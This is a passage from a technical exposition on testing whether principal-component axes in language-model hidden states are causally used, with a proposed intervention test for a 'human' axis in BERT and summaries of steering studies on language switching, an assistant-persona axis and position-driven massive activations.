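| Make a random move of the same size as the swap | *h* + \|*s*′ − *s*\|*r* | 6.26 away from (7, 4), in a random direction *r* |

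*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses similar methods, each to answer a different question. Adding a direction shows whether it can change the output, and removing it shows whether the output depends on it. Swapping can show how few dimensions are enough to produce the effect. Swapping also uses only scores from real sentences, so it is less likely to push a hidden state far outside its normal range.

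In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used swaps to study how Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers. In a prompt that asked for the larger of 3 and 10, they replaced internal activations with those from a prompt about 60 and 10. When the swap worked, the model answered 3, not 60. It had apparently identified which position held the larger number and then copied whatever number was there.

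The numbers formed a curve in a plot of two principal components, but swapping scores along a single straight direction was enough to change the model's comparison. That direction was sometimes a principal component. Where the components had no causal effect, Hindupur and colleagues searched directly for a direction along which swaps changed the answer. A plot of components may therefore show a clear shape that the model doesn't use for the task.

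### A test for "human"

With BERT, an analyst could test the axis for body and rights as follows:

1. Fit the axis at layer 7 and choose new sentences from other books. In each, hide the word after "human" and compute the score with that word hidden.
2. Write down the prediction. For example, a move towards the rights pole should make "rights" and "dignity" more probable as the hidden word, and "body" and "skull" less probable.
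3. Change only the hidden state of "human" at layer 7, run the remaining layers and record the probabilities. Do this for removing, adding and swapping.
4. Repeat step 3 with 100 random axes, moving each hidden state by the same distance as before. If the axis makes no difference, it has only about a 1 percent chance of beating all 100.
5. Hide a word elsewhere in the sentence that has nothing to do with the axis. If its probability changes just as much, the intervention has probably just disrupted the model.

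The distance in step 4 matters most when removing a component, because removing the score on a typical random axis barely changes a hidden state. A fair comparison moves the hidden state in a random direction by the same distance that removing the real component moved it.

An analyst can't run this test on the axes that Wang and colleagues found, because those axes come from BERT's last layer. A change there could affect only BERT's prediction for "human" itself, since no later layer could pass the change on to the other words. The analyst would have to refit the axes at an earlier layer.

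### Switching a model's language

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran such a test on the language a model replies in. The main experiments used Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. For each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, chose the component that best separated the two languages, and added a multiple of the average gap between them to the hidden states.

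With English prompts, the unmodified model wrote no Chinese. A move of five times the average gap at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4 percent, while random moves of the same size raised it to 2.7 percent. In the other direction, the move lowered the share from 89 percent to 0.1 percent, while random moves lowered it to 86.6 percent.

Removing the component had less effect. Removing it in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese at 89 percent. Only removing it at the last layer reduced the share, to 17.6 percent. The component can therefore control the language, but the model doesn't need it in most layers. Srivastav suggests that the model also stores the language along other directions.

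The study has several limits:

- Srivastav used the language labels to pick the component, so the experiment doesn't test a name that someone arrived at by reading sentences.
- The moves were large. Even one of the better settings used three times the average gap, so the hidden states may have been unlike those of real text.
- Strong moves in the last layer made the model repeat itself.
- The main measure counts Chinese characters, not whether the reply keeps its meaning. In one Spanish example, a reply about a named diabetes researcher became a vague question about what the user wanted to know.
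- Both models were small, and in the late layers of the other one, Llama 3.2 1B, random moves also changed the language to some extent.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a name chosen for an axis by inspection. They had three larger models answer questions while playing up to 275 characters, averaged the hidden states for each character and applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first component had characters such as "bard" and "ghost" at one pole and "reviewer" and "consultant" at the other. Lu and colleagues concluded that this component measures how close a character is to the models' usual persona, a helpful assistant.

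Moving the models away from the assistant pole made them act less like assistants, as expected from the pole's name. When Qwen 3 32B was asked to play an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after the move it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Most of these experiments used the difference between the average hidden state of the usual persona and that of the characters, rather than the first component itself. In the middle layer, this difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the component. Lu and colleagues found that the two worked about equally well, but they recommend the difference because the first component might represent something else in another model.

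### Large effects without a concept

Removing a component can badly damage the model's predictions even if the component has no interesting meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) computed the principal components of all tokens in a middle layer and set the score on one component to its overall average. They also replaced the score on the first component with the average for the token's position in the text. The table gives their results, converted to the geometric mean of the factor by which the correct next token became less probable.

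| Model | First component removed | First component set to position average | Second component removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 350 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In every model except Qwen, the damage almost disappeared when each token received the usual score for its position. These models depend on the score being roughly right for each position, but hardly depend on the differences between texts that an analyst of word usage would want to name. In Llama, the component mostly reflects extreme values at the first token. It explained 97 percent of the variance over all tokens, but when the first position was excluded, the leading component explained only 3 percent.

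The last column is a weak control because removing a random direction changes the hidden states little. The comparison with position averages is more informative and easy to adapt. If removing an axis for "human" changes BERT's predictions, the analyst can instead replace each score on the axis with the average for sentences in which "human" has the same position. If the predictions no longer change, the axis probably matters because of position, not meaning.

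### Describing texts without explaining the model

Describing how writers used a word doesn't require showing that the model uses the axis. Kitouni and colleagues propose asking "What can the model tell us about the data?" as well as how the model makes its predictions. A historian who compares novels with scientific books is asking about the data. If the scores separate uses about the body from uses about rights in new books, and readers who don't know the scores agree, the description is accurate even if BERT doesn't use the axis.

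A successful intervention wouldn't show that the description of an axis is correct either. Intervening on Srivastav's axis can make a model switch to Chinese, but a collection of English novels would hardly vary along it.

This defence doesn't cover every claim an analyst might make. "BERT treats humans as a species when it predicts words" is a claim about the model and needs an intervention. "The main difference in how writers use 'human' is between body and rights" is a claim about texts, but it assumes that the model gives the most variance to the most important differences. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, variance also depended on how easy a feature was to compute and when the network learned it, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption. An analyst can check the ranking by repeating the decomposition with a model trained on different data. If the distinction between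 body and rights comes first in BERT but seventh in the other model, it may be real in both, but its rank is weak evidence about the writers.
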